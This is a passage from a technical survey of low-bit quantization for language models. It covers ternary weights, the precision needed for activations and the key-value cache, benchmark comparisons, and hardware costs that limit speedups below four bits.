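| RoleQ | Finished model | About 2 million |
| CAT-Q | Finished model | About 1 million, used 60 times |

BitCPM4 is OpenBMB's earlier ternary series, from *MiniCPM4* (2025). Its 1-billion-parameter model scored 60.8 on GSM8K, slightly above BitNet's 58.6, with a tenth of the training tokens. OpenBMB concluded that ternary training from scratch is unnecessary, which fits the 90/10 training split that Liu and colleagues found best. *Ternix* (2026) goes further by training a ternary model to imitate Qwen3.5-9B for only 40,000 steps.

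CAT-Q, by Intel researchers, keeps the weights close to their original values and learns where to round them. It learns a scale, a shift and a threshold between zero and nonzero for each group of weights. For most of the process, it replaces the rounding step function with a smooth curve so that the gradients are meaningful, and gradually steepens the curve until it is almost a step function. The method takes from 8 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 480 GPU-hours for one with 235 billion.

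Wang and colleagues write that CAT-Q beats BitNet models of similar size with 100,000 times fewer training tokens, but they count only the tokens used for conversion. The models they converted had already trained on far more text than those BitNet models, which trained on 100 billion tokens. CAT-Q greatly reduces the training needed to obtain a ternary model when a good 16-bit model already exists.

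The conversions that use the least compute lose a great deal of knowledge. *RoleQ* (Knittel, Helbling and Pfister, 2026) converted Qwen3-8B-Base to 1.59 bits per weight in a few GPU-hours, and the model's MMLU score fell from 77 to 47.6. Earlier quick methods scored only 26 to 35, and guessing gives 25. OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter model, with much more training, fell only from 75.8 to 70.7.

RoleQ mainly changes which weights share a scale. In a transformer, each layer reads from a common list of numbers and adds its results back to it. RoleQ gives a separate scale to each set of weights a neuron uses to read from this list and to each set it uses to write to it. This change alone raised a 14-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25.4 to 38.5 at the same number of bits. Knittel and colleagues could also give a second set of ternary values to the neurons whose errors hurt the model most.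 This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 62.8 at 2.16 bits per weight, recovering about half of what it had lost.

The losses vary a lot between tasks. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted the model to ternary weights on a single consumer GPU, and its average over ten comparisons fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. It lost 3.3 points on BoolQ, where the answer is in the text supplied with the question, but 15.4 on ARC-Challenge and 17.5 on MMLU, where the model has to know the answer. The researchers cautiously suggest that ternary rounding harms stored facts more than the ability to use context.

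Their storage figures are also disappointing. The ternary layers need 1.641 bits per weight, but the embeddings and output layer stay at 16 bits, and the packed file takes up 3.96 gibibytes (4.25 gigabytes), about half the original size. Storing the same layers in NVFP4 and leaving the rest at 16 bits would take about 3.6 gigabytes. A better packed ternary file could be much smaller than either. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, a "1.58-bit" model that takes up 6.47 bits per parameter on disk because of its large 16-bit embedding table. Embeddings matter much less in very large models.

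### What counts as a fair baseline

Most claims that ternary models match full precision are based on comparisons with 16-bit models of the same parameter count. These comparisons isolate the effect of rounding, but a four-bit model that uses the same memory is a more useful baseline for choosing a number format, because hardly anyone needs to deploy large models at 16 bits any more.

Microsoft compared BitNet 2B4T with Qwen2.5-1.5B rounded to four bits. BitNet averaged 55.0 and the better of the two four-bit versions 52.2, although BitNet took up less memory (0.4 gigabytes against 0.7) and had trained on 4 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. These averages cover only three tests and leave out MATH-500 and the coding test, on which the 16-bit Qwen model beat BitNet by about 10 and 12 points. Such a comparison also goes out of date quickly. The 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B that Sukthanker and Cameron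 tested takes up about as much memory as the four-bit Qwen2.5 and scores 76.0% on MATH-500, against BitNet's 43.4%, though it writes out long reasoning first.

OpenBMB's scores allow a better comparison, between models that would take up about the same memory. Eight billion ternary weights at 1.63 bits take up about 1.6 gigabytes, as do three billion weights in MXFP4. The 8-billion-parameter ternary model averaged 77.8, while the 3-billion-parameter conventional model averaged 74.4 at 16 bits and would be unlikely to do better at four. The ternary model also scored higher on GSM8K, at 85.8 against 81.6. This is probably the best evidence for ternary weights, though the size estimates leave out the embeddings, and the larger model needs more computation to train and run. The tests also need only short answers. On AIME, where models write longer ones, the smaller four-bit Qwen3 model probably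 beats the larger two-bit one.

Spectra's loss results, by contrast, favor four-bit weights over ternary ones. Its 3.9-billion-parameter ternary model had the same validation loss as its 1.1-billion-parameter 16-bit model, so each ternary weight was worth about 0.28 of a 16-bit weight. Matching one 16-bit weight would then take about 5.7 bits, which is more than four-bit storage needs. Maskey and colleagues' formula, fitted to models with finer scales, would make a ternary weight worth 0.38 of a 16-bit weight, so matching one would take about 4.2 bits. The case for ternary weights over four-bit ones therefore depends on whether one trusts the loss or the short tests, and on the details of the format.

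Veldanda showed how much results can depend on which 16- or 32-bit model is used as the baseline. Another developer had reported that a ternary model of 60,000 parameters, with a mixed design, beat a full-precision transformer by 22%. Veldanda trained transformers of five shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, with nearly equal parameter counts. After 16 million bytes of text, the worst shape had a 22.6% higher loss than the best. The mixed design's advantage over the best shape was within the noise. The order reversed with more training, and the best shape at 16 million bytes was the worst of the three tested at 130 million.

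The measured loss from ternary weights also depends on the baseline. At 130 million bytes, Veldanda's wide transformer lost 5.3% from ternary rounding, but the loss is 7.8% when the best ternary transformer is compared with the best full-precision one. These percentages are weak evidence about large models, because the models tested are about 130,000 times smaller than OpenBMB's largest and their transformers kept 11–22% of their parameters in full precision. Developers of large models also know far more about which shapes work. Still, any loss measured against a single baseline may depend on which baseline was chosen.

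The way developers report scores can also make a ternary model look better than it is. OpenBMB's smallest model scored 43.6 on BoolQ, where the original scored 62.3. That is 70% retention, but BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score 50. Malik and colleagues subtract the guessing score from both models' scores before calculating the percentage. Doing the same for MMLU lowers the retention of OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter model from 93% to 90%.

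In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) use a more unusual measure, the gap between a model's perplexity on its training text and on new text. Their ternary model with 132 million parameters had almost no gap, while its 32-bit counterpart did far better on the training text. They present the small gap as a benefit, saying that ternary weights prevent overfitting. But the ternary model had mostly just learned less, since its perplexity on the new text was 58.4, compared with 28.3 for the 32-bit model.

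### The largest ternary models

The largest ternary model in the census of Georganas and colleagues is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter mixture of experts that Intel's researchers converted with CAT-Q. The largest that isn't a conversion of someone else's model is DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026), which has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. DeepGrove promotes the model's reasoning but warns that it may do worse on agent tasks, for which it has had little training.

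Nargund and Shukla write that Microsoft trained BitNet models with up to 70 billion parameters. Microsoft measured the speed and memory use of a model that size, but it reported quality results only for models with up to 3.9 billion.

No frontier laboratory appears to have released a ternary version of one of its main models, but large companies have published small ternary models. Besides BitNet, Microsoft has a speech recognizer with a ternary language model for ordinary processors, described in *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* by Xu, Song and colleagues. Meta's researchers have released ternary models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

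Developers have a considerable incentive to go below four bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes if all were in MXFP4, and about 0.6 terabytes at 1.75 bits each. Most weights in such models belong to experts, which tolerate coarse rounding best. Ternary training slows a run by only about 5%, and a laboratory could use it for just the last part of the run.

But a laboratory would be risking an expensive model, because trained ternary models have been compared with matched baselines only up to 8 billion parameters. Models with four-bit experts lose almost no accuracy, while ternary models lose several points on knowledge and mathematics, which is where laboratories compete. Current GPUs have no ternary arithmetic, so for now the gain would come only from compressed storage. Ma and colleagues called for new hardware in 2024, but chipmakers have little reason to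 build it until there are large ternary models to run. Laboratories seldom disclose the formats of their closed models, so the lack of a public release is only weak evidence that none has tried.

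## Why activations and the key-value cache need more bits than weights

Models with ternary or two-bit weights usually have 8-bit or 16-bit activations. This limits how much the narrow weights can speed up arithmetic, because both inputs to a multiplier must be narrow for the full gain. The key-value cache only has to be narrow in memory, and researchers have compressed it to 2–3 bits with small losses on many tests. Even so, serving systems usually store it in 8 or 16 bits.

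### Both operands have to be narrow

A circuit that multiplies two binary integers multiplies every bit of the first by every bit of the second and adds up the results. It therefore needs 64 one-bit products for two 8-bit numbers, 16 for two 4-bit numbers, and 32 for a 4-bit weight and an 8-bit activation. But chips have multipliers for only a few formats, and a chip without a circuit for the mixed pair has to widen the narrower number first. For example, the software that Georganas and colleagues wrote for ternary models expands the weights to 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the multiplications run no faster than in an 8-bit or 16-bit model.

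Amazon's Trainium 3 chip supports W4A8 (4-bit weights with 8-bit activations) in hardware. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says this doubles the rate at which the chip loads weights, which is a gain in data movement rather than in multiplications per second.

Even a circuit for 2-bit weights and 8-bit activations would need 2 × 8 = 16 one-bit products, as many as the 4-bit multipliers already on chips. Going well below 16 requires narrower activations too. Using 3 bits for both weights and activations would need 9 products, and using 2 bits for both would need 4. Ternary weights turn multiplication into addition, but the adders still have to be wide enough for the activations.

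Attention has the same constraint, and the chip computes both of its operands at run time. Native low-bit attention therefore needs low-bit queries as well as a low-bit cache. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, describes two approaches in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system. The FP8 mode rounds queries, keys and values to 8 bits and multiplies them in that format. The TurboQuant mode stores the cache in as few as 3 bits but expands it to 16 bits before multiplying.

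### How one outlier coarsens its block

A token's activations form a list, and each position in the list is a channel. In language models, a few channels hold far larger values than the rest, often for nearly every token. Suppose four neighbouring activations are 42, 2.6, −1.5 and 0.9, and share one scale:

| Format | Smallest step | Restored values |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 0.33 | 42, 2.65, −1.65, 0.99 |
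| FP4 | 3.5 | 42, 3.5, 0, 0 |
| 4-bit integers | 6 | 42, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3-bit integers | 14 | 42, 0, 0, 0 |

Eight bits are enough to preserve the small values, but four-bit integers round everything except the outlier to zero. FP4 does slightly better because the values it can represent are closer together near zero.

Giving the outlier channel its own scale would solve the problem, but native arithmetic doesn't allow it. The chip adds the products from all channels in a block before applying a scale, so those products must share one scale. Software can divide the outlier channel by a constant and multiply the matching weights by it in advance, but this makes the weights harder to round accurately.

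*Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) found that converting Qwen3-8B's activations to four-bit integers reduced their signal-to-noise ratio to below 10 decibels in nearly all layers, and to 5 decibels in some. At 10 decibels, the squared error is a tenth of the signal's mean square, which corresponds to 1.7 effective bits, and 5 decibels corresponds to 0.8. Four-bit integers reach 3.14 effective bits on Gaussian data, so the irregular distribution of real activations reduces precision by about 1.5 effective bits or more in nearly all layers.

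### Why activations can't use the remedies for weights

Software can spend minutes or days choosing good codes for weights, because the weights don't change afterwards. The chip computes activations as the model runs, and the next layer needs them immediately.

Llama-3.1-8B feeds about 850,000 activations per token into its weight matrices. Balın's GPU encoder for trellis codes takes just under two minutes to encode the roughly 7 billion weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 60 million values per second. At that speed, encoding the activations would take about 15 milliseconds for one token and nearly five minutes for a 20,000-token prompt. By comparison, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues report in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that a whole decode step for this model takes about 6.4 milliseconds on an H100 when the context is short.

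A faster search would not help much, because joint codes save only memory traffic, and activations account for little of that during decode. To speed up arithmetic, each activation has to fit by itself into a number with few bits.

Rotations are fast enough to use at run time. A Hadamard transform turns the four activations above into 22.0, 18.5, 22.6 and 20.9. The four-bit integer step then falls from 6 to 3.2, and rotating the rounded values back gives 42.0, 3.2, 0 and 0. The squared error falls by about two thirds, but the two smallest values still become zero.

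Li, An and colleagues (2026) explain in *InfoQuant* that lowering the peak is not enough, because the values also have to spread out within their range. Otherwise most of them will share a few levels, as in the example, where the four rotated values use only two of the fifteen. *InfoQuant* therefore looks for a rotation that both reduces the range and spreads the values within it.

Smaller blocks limit how many values lose precision because of an outlier. In NVFP4, only the 15 other values in its block are affected. But if the same channel is large for every token, the same 15 neighbouring channels lose precision each time.

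A third remedy is mixed precision, which uses more bits for the parts that need them. Most methods choose those parts in advance from sample text, so they miss whatever is unusual about a particular prompt. *PLoQ* (Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the dominant patterns in the activations while the model reads the prompt, then reuses them for the whole answer, which spreads the computation for the analysis over many tokens. It quantizes the dominant component separately and adds it back during the matrix multiplication.

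### Accuracy with 8-bit, 4-bit and narrower activations

Eight-bit activations cause almost no loss of quality, even in ternary models. Four-bit activations work in some large models, such as the retrained Nemotron 3.5 Super, but are harder to use in smaller models and in models that aren't retrained. PLoQ, with about 4.2 bits per activation, had lower perplexity than the best earlier method on all six Llama and Qwen models tested, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. It removed up to 46% of the increase in perplexity that four-bit activations still caused with the earlier method. So in November 2026, researchers were still working to remove the loss at four bits.

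Microsoft's researchers also tried narrower activations in BitNet models. BitNet a4.8 (2024) used four bits for the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers but kept intermediate values at eight bits and set many of them to zero. BitNet v2 (2025) applied a Hadamard transform at run time so that the intermediate values could also use four bits. Both papers reported small losses in accuracy, but these models train with rounded activations from the start, a risk few developers of large models would want to take.

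Few results exist for three-bit and two-bit activations in large language models, but a calculation on Gaussian data indicates the difficulty. When a chip multiplies rounded weights by rounded activations, their relative squared errors roughly add. With NVFP4 for both, the error in a layer's output is about 1.8% of its variance. The best possible method of rounding each value separately gives about 7% with three bits for both and 22% with two. Two-bit weights with 8-bit activations give about 12%, so reducing the activations to two bits nearly doubles an error that already requires extensive retraining. Real activations have outliers, which increase all of these errors unless the software removes them first.

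### The cache takes over as users and context grow

The cache also holds activations, but the chip keeps these and reads them again for every later token. In a long answer, the chip reads an early token's keys and values tens of thousands of times. According to AWS's *KV Cache Quantization*, a guide for users of its chips, the cache usually uses the most memory in high-throughput serving.

Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, measured how the time for one decode step of Qwen3-8B on an H100 changes with the number of users. "Weights" here means the multiplications with weight matrices, and the last column is for OSCAR, a two-bit cache format:

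| Users | Weights, 16-bit cache | Attention, 16-bit cache | Attention, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 ms | 3.8 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 4.4 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 32 | 5.7 ms | 17.0 ms | 8.5 ms |
| 64 | out of memory | out of memory | 16.2 ms |

With 32 users, attention takes 73% of the step, so narrower weights could speed up only the other 27%. OSCAR shrinks the key-value cache about sevenfold but only halves the attention time. The smaller cache also leaves room for more users.

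### Keys and values need different scales

Rounding errors matter more in keys than in values. A token's attention weight is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score comes from multiplying the query by that token's key. If rounding makes a key 10% too long, a score of 10 becomes 11, and the token gets about 2.7 times as much weight before normalization. Values are only combined in a weighted average, so independent errors in them partly cancel.

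Keys also have persistent outlier channels. Suppose one channel has the values 0.9, −1.4, 1.6 and 0.1 for four successive tokens, and another has 38, 41, 40 and 42. Two bits give four levels. If both channels of the first token share a scale and an offset, the levels must span 0.9 to 38, in steps of about 12. With a separate scale and offset for each channel, the steps are 1.0 in the first channel and 1.3 in the second.

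A cache that the chip expands before multiplying can use such scales, though native arithmetic could not easily do so. KIVI, a 2024 method, therefore scales keys per channel and values per token. A separate scale for each token confines a value's rounding error to that token, and most tokens receive little attention. KVQuant, from the same year, also rounds keys per channel, but does so before the model encodes each token's position, because that step mixes channels and blurs the outlier pattern. It spaces its levels unevenly and stores extreme values separately.

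Even so, keys remain harder to quantize than values. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) found in *KVarN* that keys accounted for over 98% of the largest 5% of KIVI's errors in Llama-3.1-8B.

Rotations sometimes help here too. The Hadamard transform that turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4 also does the reverse, so it can create an outlier. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlagRot*, found both flat and spiky pieces within single keys, so they rotate only the pieces that benefit. This improved on two-bit KIVI for three of the four models they tested, by 2.9 points in a test with 128,000 tokens.

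OSCAR chooses its rotation from sample text so that the rounding error falls mostly in directions that queries rarely use. Where the error falls matters more than how smooth the cache is. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the average score was 70.0 with OSCAR's rotation, 32.8 with a plain Hadamard transform, and 31.1 with a rotation fitted to the keys and values themselves instead of to how attention uses them.

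### How errors build up in long answers

Many tests of cache quantization process a long prompt in one pass and then round the cache once. When a model generates a long answer, however, it computes each new token from a rounded cache, so the new keys and values are already slightly wrong before the software rounds them too. Both errors affect later tokens. Perplexity tests that process the text in parallel don't measure this effect.

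Muller and colleagues simulated it by rounding the cache after each block of tokens and computing the next block from the rounded version. They then split the error in each key $K$ into a part from its length and a part from its direction:

$$\|K-\hat K\|^2 = (\|K\|-\|\hat K\|)^2 + 2\|K\|\|\hat K\|(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\hat K$ is the rounded key and $\theta$ the angle between the two. The largest errors came mostly from wrong lengths. Correcting only the worst 5% of errors improved the model's predictions more than correcting the other 95%, even though the 95% contained more of the total squared error. Effective bits, which depend only on the total, are therefore a poorer guide for caches than for weights.

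KVarN, their own method, rotates each token's keys and values and then rescales them both by channel and by token, which preserves the lengths better. On Qwen3-4B, it compares with earlier methods as follows:

| Cache format | Bits per value | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 16 | 61.1% | 82.6% |
| TurboQuant | 4.6 | 48.9% | 77.0% |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0% | 67.5% |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5% | 77.8% |
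| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0% | 79.2% |

TurboQuant nominally uses three bits here, but the average is higher, probably because vLLM leaves the first and last layers unrounded. The AIME scores vary by several points from run to run, so the loss on MATH-500 is the clearer result. The added scaling takes 1.9 milliseconds for every 128 tokens, which take about a second to generate.

### Caches at four, three and two bits

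Zhou and colleagues compared four models on five reasoning and coding tests, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. OSCAR's cache uses 2.3 to 2.5 bits per value including scales:

| Model | 16 bits | Saw-INT4 (4.25 bits) | TurboQuant (3.25 bits) | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 73.1 | 31.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.2 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
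| GLM-4.7 (358B) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

Larger models tolerate a low-bit cache better, as they do low-bit weights. The quantization method matters more than the bit width, since OSCAR did much better than TurboQuant on the smaller models while using fewer bits.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the baselines are set up differently. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored zero on AIME 2025 with a two-bit cache using QuaRot, which applies a plain Hadamard rotation. Their setup gave each token its own scales and rounded every token. In Muller and colleagues' tests, another version of the model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 with QuaRot. Their setup followed KIVI in processing keys in chunks of tokens, and probably gave each channel its own scale.

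OSCAR keeps the first 64 tokens and the latest 256 at 16 bits. The first few tokens often receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content. These 320 tokens are 0.24% of a 128,000-token context, but without this protection the two-bit Qwen3-4B scored zero on every test. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) protects the same number of tokens.

Rounding the cache can cause losses on long documents that don't appear on reasoning tests. On a test of finding planted facts in 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 99.7% with an unrounded cache and 97.8% with OSCAR. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 81.0% and 39.5%. Qwen3-8B fell from 78.2% to 45.0%, while GLM-4.7 lost nothing. Kurtić and colleagues also found that the damage from a three-bit TurboQuant cache was concentrated in the longest documents. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's overall score on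 the long-context test MRCR fell from 45.8% to 31.2%. On reasoning tests, the related thinking model lost about 20 points with three bits but kept 96% of its accuracy with four.

Newer methods have improved on these results. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat OSCAR's rotation at two bits on every model and task tested. *SealKV* (Balın, December 2026) applied trellis codes to the cache, which Balın's earlier paper had only mentioned as a possible use. Once a block of tokens is complete, SealKV subtracts an offset that neighbouring tokens share in each channel, then encodes the result. It is effectively lossless at three bits and above. At two bits, it shrinks the cache 6.6-fold, which implies about 2.4 bits per value with overheads, and it lost as little as 0.37 points on Qwen3-14B.

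Coding several channels together is an older idea. Coupled quantization replaces each group of two or four channels with an 8-bit index into a codebook, which gives four or two bits per value. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this preserves perplexity better than rounding values one at a time. But looking up values in the codebook is slow on current chips. On an NVIDIA A800 with 1,024 cached tokens, attention took longer with the two-bit version than with an unquantized cache.

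Below two bits per value, accuracy often collapses unless the method compensates for the lost precision. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-bit cache lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of long-document tests from 84.2% to 47.8%. Restoring the ranking of the most likely next tokens at risky steps brought the score back to 83.2%. *LoopVQ* (2026) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times. At half a bit per value, coupled quantization lowered the model's average reasoning score from 56.4 to 15.7, while the paper's own method kept it at 50.8. This result may not carry over to ordinary transformers, whose caches probably contain less repetition.

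### What serving systems use

vLLM rounds the cache only if the operator asks for it. Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 for those who do, and 16 bits where memory is plentiful. They advise against three-bit TurboQuant without thorough testing. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, an FP8 cache with FP8 attention cost at most one or two points on reasoning tests. On an H100, each cached token then added only 54% as much time to a decode step as with a 16-bit cache.

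TurboQuant's smaller cache cut vLLM's throughput to between 66% and 80% of the 16-bit level with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, because the chip had to expand the cache for every new token. When memory ran out during a burst of requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the smaller cache cut the longest waits for a first token from about 17 seconds to under 3.5, though FP8 cut them further, to about 1.3.

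Four-bit caches are starting to appear in products. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports accuracy losses below 1% with an NVFP4 cache, which takes up to half the memory of an FP8 cache. AMD's engineers have combined a four-bit cache with software that moves rarely used entries to the processor's main memory (Rana, Bao and colleagues, 2026, *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*).

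Amazon's upcoming Trainium 4 is the most prominent chip with hardware for compressed caches. Diamant (2026) presents its built-in trellis decoder in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*. Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), an automated summary of that announcement, reports that the cache is compressed 3.5-fold but does not name the baseline. The compressed cache would use about 4.6 bits per value if the baseline is 16 bits, which is above four bits, or about 2.3 if it is 8 bits. The 16-bit baseline is more likely, because a four-bit cache with SealKV's overheads would be about 3.6 times smaller than a 16-bit one.

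### Whether the cache could go below four bits first

For storage, the cache is more like weights than activations. The chip writes each entry once and reads it many times, so careful encoding is worthwhile, and the chip can expand the entries before multiplying. The cache also has fewer values to encode than the activations do. Llama-3.1-8B adds 65,536 values to its cache per token, a thirteenth as many as the activations that enter its weight matrices. Encoding the cache values at 60 million per second takes about a millisecond.

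The search still has to be faster than it is for weights, since a 20,000-token prompt would take 22 seconds at that speed. SealKV uses a shorter trellis, which loses little accuracy. *MiSTiQ* (Gordon, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the most promising paths instead of searching all of them. It stores each value in about 1.25 bits and expands the cache directly into formats such as NVFP4, so the chip could also do the attention arithmetic in four bits. It had lower perplexity and better scores on school mathematics than the other methods tested at that size.

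Without retraining, models lose far less accuracy with the best two-bit caches than with two-bit weights, and probably less than with three-bit weights. The cache's format is also easier to change, because an operator can switch it without new weights from the model's developer. For both reasons, the cache is a good candidate to go below four bits before activations, and perhaps before the weights of large released models.

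Going from four bits to two would add only modest speed in many cases. With a context of 64,000 tokens, SealKV raised peak decode throughput to 2.81 times the 16-bit level at four bits and 3.44 times at two, a further gain of only 22%. OSCAR was 16% faster than the four-bit Saw-INT4 for 32 users with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, and up to twice as fast for a single user with a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

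Developers are also designing models with smaller caches. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, some layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Kübler and colleagues tested this model and Llama-3.1-8B with eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 tokens each. An FP8 cache raised throughput by at most 4.8% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 14.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

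## Fixed costs that limit the speedup below four bits

Decoding with a two-bit key-value cache is often only modestly faster than with a four-bit one, because the rest of the decode step takes just as long. The same limit applies inside a single multiplier circuit and across a whole training run. As the numbers get narrower, the parts that don't shrink take up a larger share of the total.

### Inside a matrix unit

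A matrix unit fetches operands from nearby memory, multiplies them in pairs, aligns and adds the products, applies the block scales, and adds the result to a running total in the accumulator. Halving the width of both operands cuts the multiplier's work to about a quarter, but the accumulator has to stay wide because it adds up thousands of products, and dropping bits from it would add error to every output.

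In *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference*, Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026) generated a separate circuit for each combination of formats and estimated its area and power for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. The accumulator was the largest part in every format whose area they broke down, taking up 39–66% of the total. Scales that are not limited to powers of two, like NVFP4's, need their own multiplier, which took up to 36% of the area.

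Under the circuit's design rules, going from eight-bit to four-bit operands takes 28 bits off the accumulator, but going from four to three would take off only 4. The circuit adds four products at a time. Holding every possible sum exactly takes 39 bits for FP8 operands (four exponent bits and three mantissa bits) and 11 bits for FP4. The accumulator needs nine more bits in both cases to align the running total, which brings it to 48 and 20 bits. By the same rules, three-bit integers would need 7 + 9 = 16 bits.

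Zhao and colleagues also estimated the area and power of a small complete system with 64 such circuits, on-chip memory and control. At the same number of operations per second, the FP8 version took up 0.708 square millimetres and used 64.5 milliwatts. The FP4 version took up 0.606 square millimetres and used 38.3 milliwatts, which is 14% less area and 41% less power. In this design, saving energy is a better reason to use narrow formats than saving area. The system is meant for small devices, so memory and control probably take up a larger share of it than of a data-center GPU.

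Matrix units in data-center chips must also support several formats, so their adders have to be wide enough for the widest one. Cuyckens, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Precision-Scalable Microscaling Datapaths with Optimized Reduction Tree for Efficient NPU Integration* that in an earlier unit for six formats, from 8-bit integers down to MXFP4, the adders and accumulator took up 88.7% of the area and used about 85% of the energy. Their improved version still did twice as many operations per second in MXFP4 as in MXFP8, so sharing the wide parts does not rule out a large gain.

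Engineers at Meta used area figures from a production matrix unit to model how scales affect chip area. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that replacing power-of-two scales with NVFP4 scales adds 21.3% to the area of the arithmetic circuits and 12.6% to the whole unit. These percentages imply that about 41% of the unit is memory for operands and results. A narrower format would shrink the operand memory, but Meta's model keeps results at 32 bits whatever the input format.

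A designer could eliminate the scale multiplier by returning to power-of-two scales, but accuracy would suffer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on four models of one to three billion parameters, rounding weights and activations to FP4 raised perplexity by an average of 45% with power-of-two scales and 23% with NVFP4-style scales.

Delivering the operands is less of an obstacle. Four-bit units now process 64 pairs of values at a time to double the speed of eight-bit formats, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026). Sixty-four four-bit values need as many wires as 32 eight-bit values, and a two-bit format could deliver 128 pairs over the same wires. But with one scale for every 16 values, each group of 128 values would need eight scales instead of the four needed for 64, and the unit would have to add twice as many products.

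Without block scales, the savings continue below four bits. *Exploration of Unary Arithmetic-Based Matrix Multiply Units for Low Precision DL Accelerators* (2026) compares four designs of plain integer units at 8, 4 and 2 bits, and in all four, area and power fell by a steady factor each time the width halved. Designers can also share an accumulator among more multipliers, as in the cost model that Chen and colleagues used to compare integer and floating-point formats. The fixed costs therefore reduce the gain from narrower multipliers without setting a hard limit on it. However, language models need block scales most at the widths where plain integers would save the most hardware.

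### The share of bits taken by scales

NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 four-bit values, which adds 8 / 64 = 12.5% to the data. With two-bit values, the same scale would add 8 / 32 = 25%.

| Bits per value | Bits for 16 values | Added by one 8-bit scale | Storage bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 16.7% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 32 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 50% | 1.5 |

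Halving the bit width from four to two therefore lets a chip read values only 1.8 times as fast. Blocks of 32 would bring the overhead at two bits back to 12.5%, but each outlier would reduce the precision of twice as many neighbours. Meta's engineers found that 20% of activations became zero in FP4 with blocks of 32, compared with 13% with blocks of 16. Formats with fewer levels round even more small values to zero, so small blocks matter more for them.

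### Work outside the multiplications

Much of a model's work happens outside the matrix units. Between attention's two multiplications, for example, the chip turns scores into weights with the softmax, which requires computing exponentials. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) explains that Blackwell's FP4 units don't automatically speed up attention. Once the multiplications are fast, most of the time goes to the softmax, format conversions and steps that have to wait for each other.

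NVIDIA has responded to such bottlenecks by adding hardware. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA added a unit for moving blocks of data into on-chip memory in the Hopper generation, and a separate memory for accumulating results in Blackwell. Both use chip area that could have held more multipliers.

### Inkling 2 Small: a threefold peak and an 8% gain

The best public example of the gap between peak speed and the speed of a whole job comes from Thinking Machines Lab. In November 2026 the company released Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 594 billion parameters that uses 17 billion per token (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It trained the model on GB300 systems, where each GPU has a peak throughput of 15 PFLOPS (15,000 trillion operations per second) in NVFP4 and 5 PFLOPS in MXFP8. The four-bit recipe made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement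 learning 20% faster than training entirely in MXFP8.

Thinking Machines Lab used four bits for only part of its training. The forward pass, in which the model processes text and makes predictions, used the four-bit format NVFP4 in the expert layers. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, stayed in the eight-bit format MXFP8. Random rounding errors in the backward pass largely average out over the many tokens in a batch, but systematic ones can build up, as in NVIDIA's four-bit training.

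The backward pass does two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to pass a gradient back to the previous layer. So even in the expert layers, about two thirds of the multiplications stayed at eight bits.

Amdahl's law gives the share of the time that became faster. If a fraction $f$ of a job's time speeds up by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

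$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}.$$

An overall speedup of 1.08 with $s = 3$ gives $f \approx 0.11$, so the accelerated work originally took about 11% of the total time. Doubling the speed of that work, to six times the MXFP8 rate, would reduce the total time from 92.6% to 90.7% of the original, a further gain of about 2%. Even if the work took no time, training would be only 4% faster than at $s = 3$.

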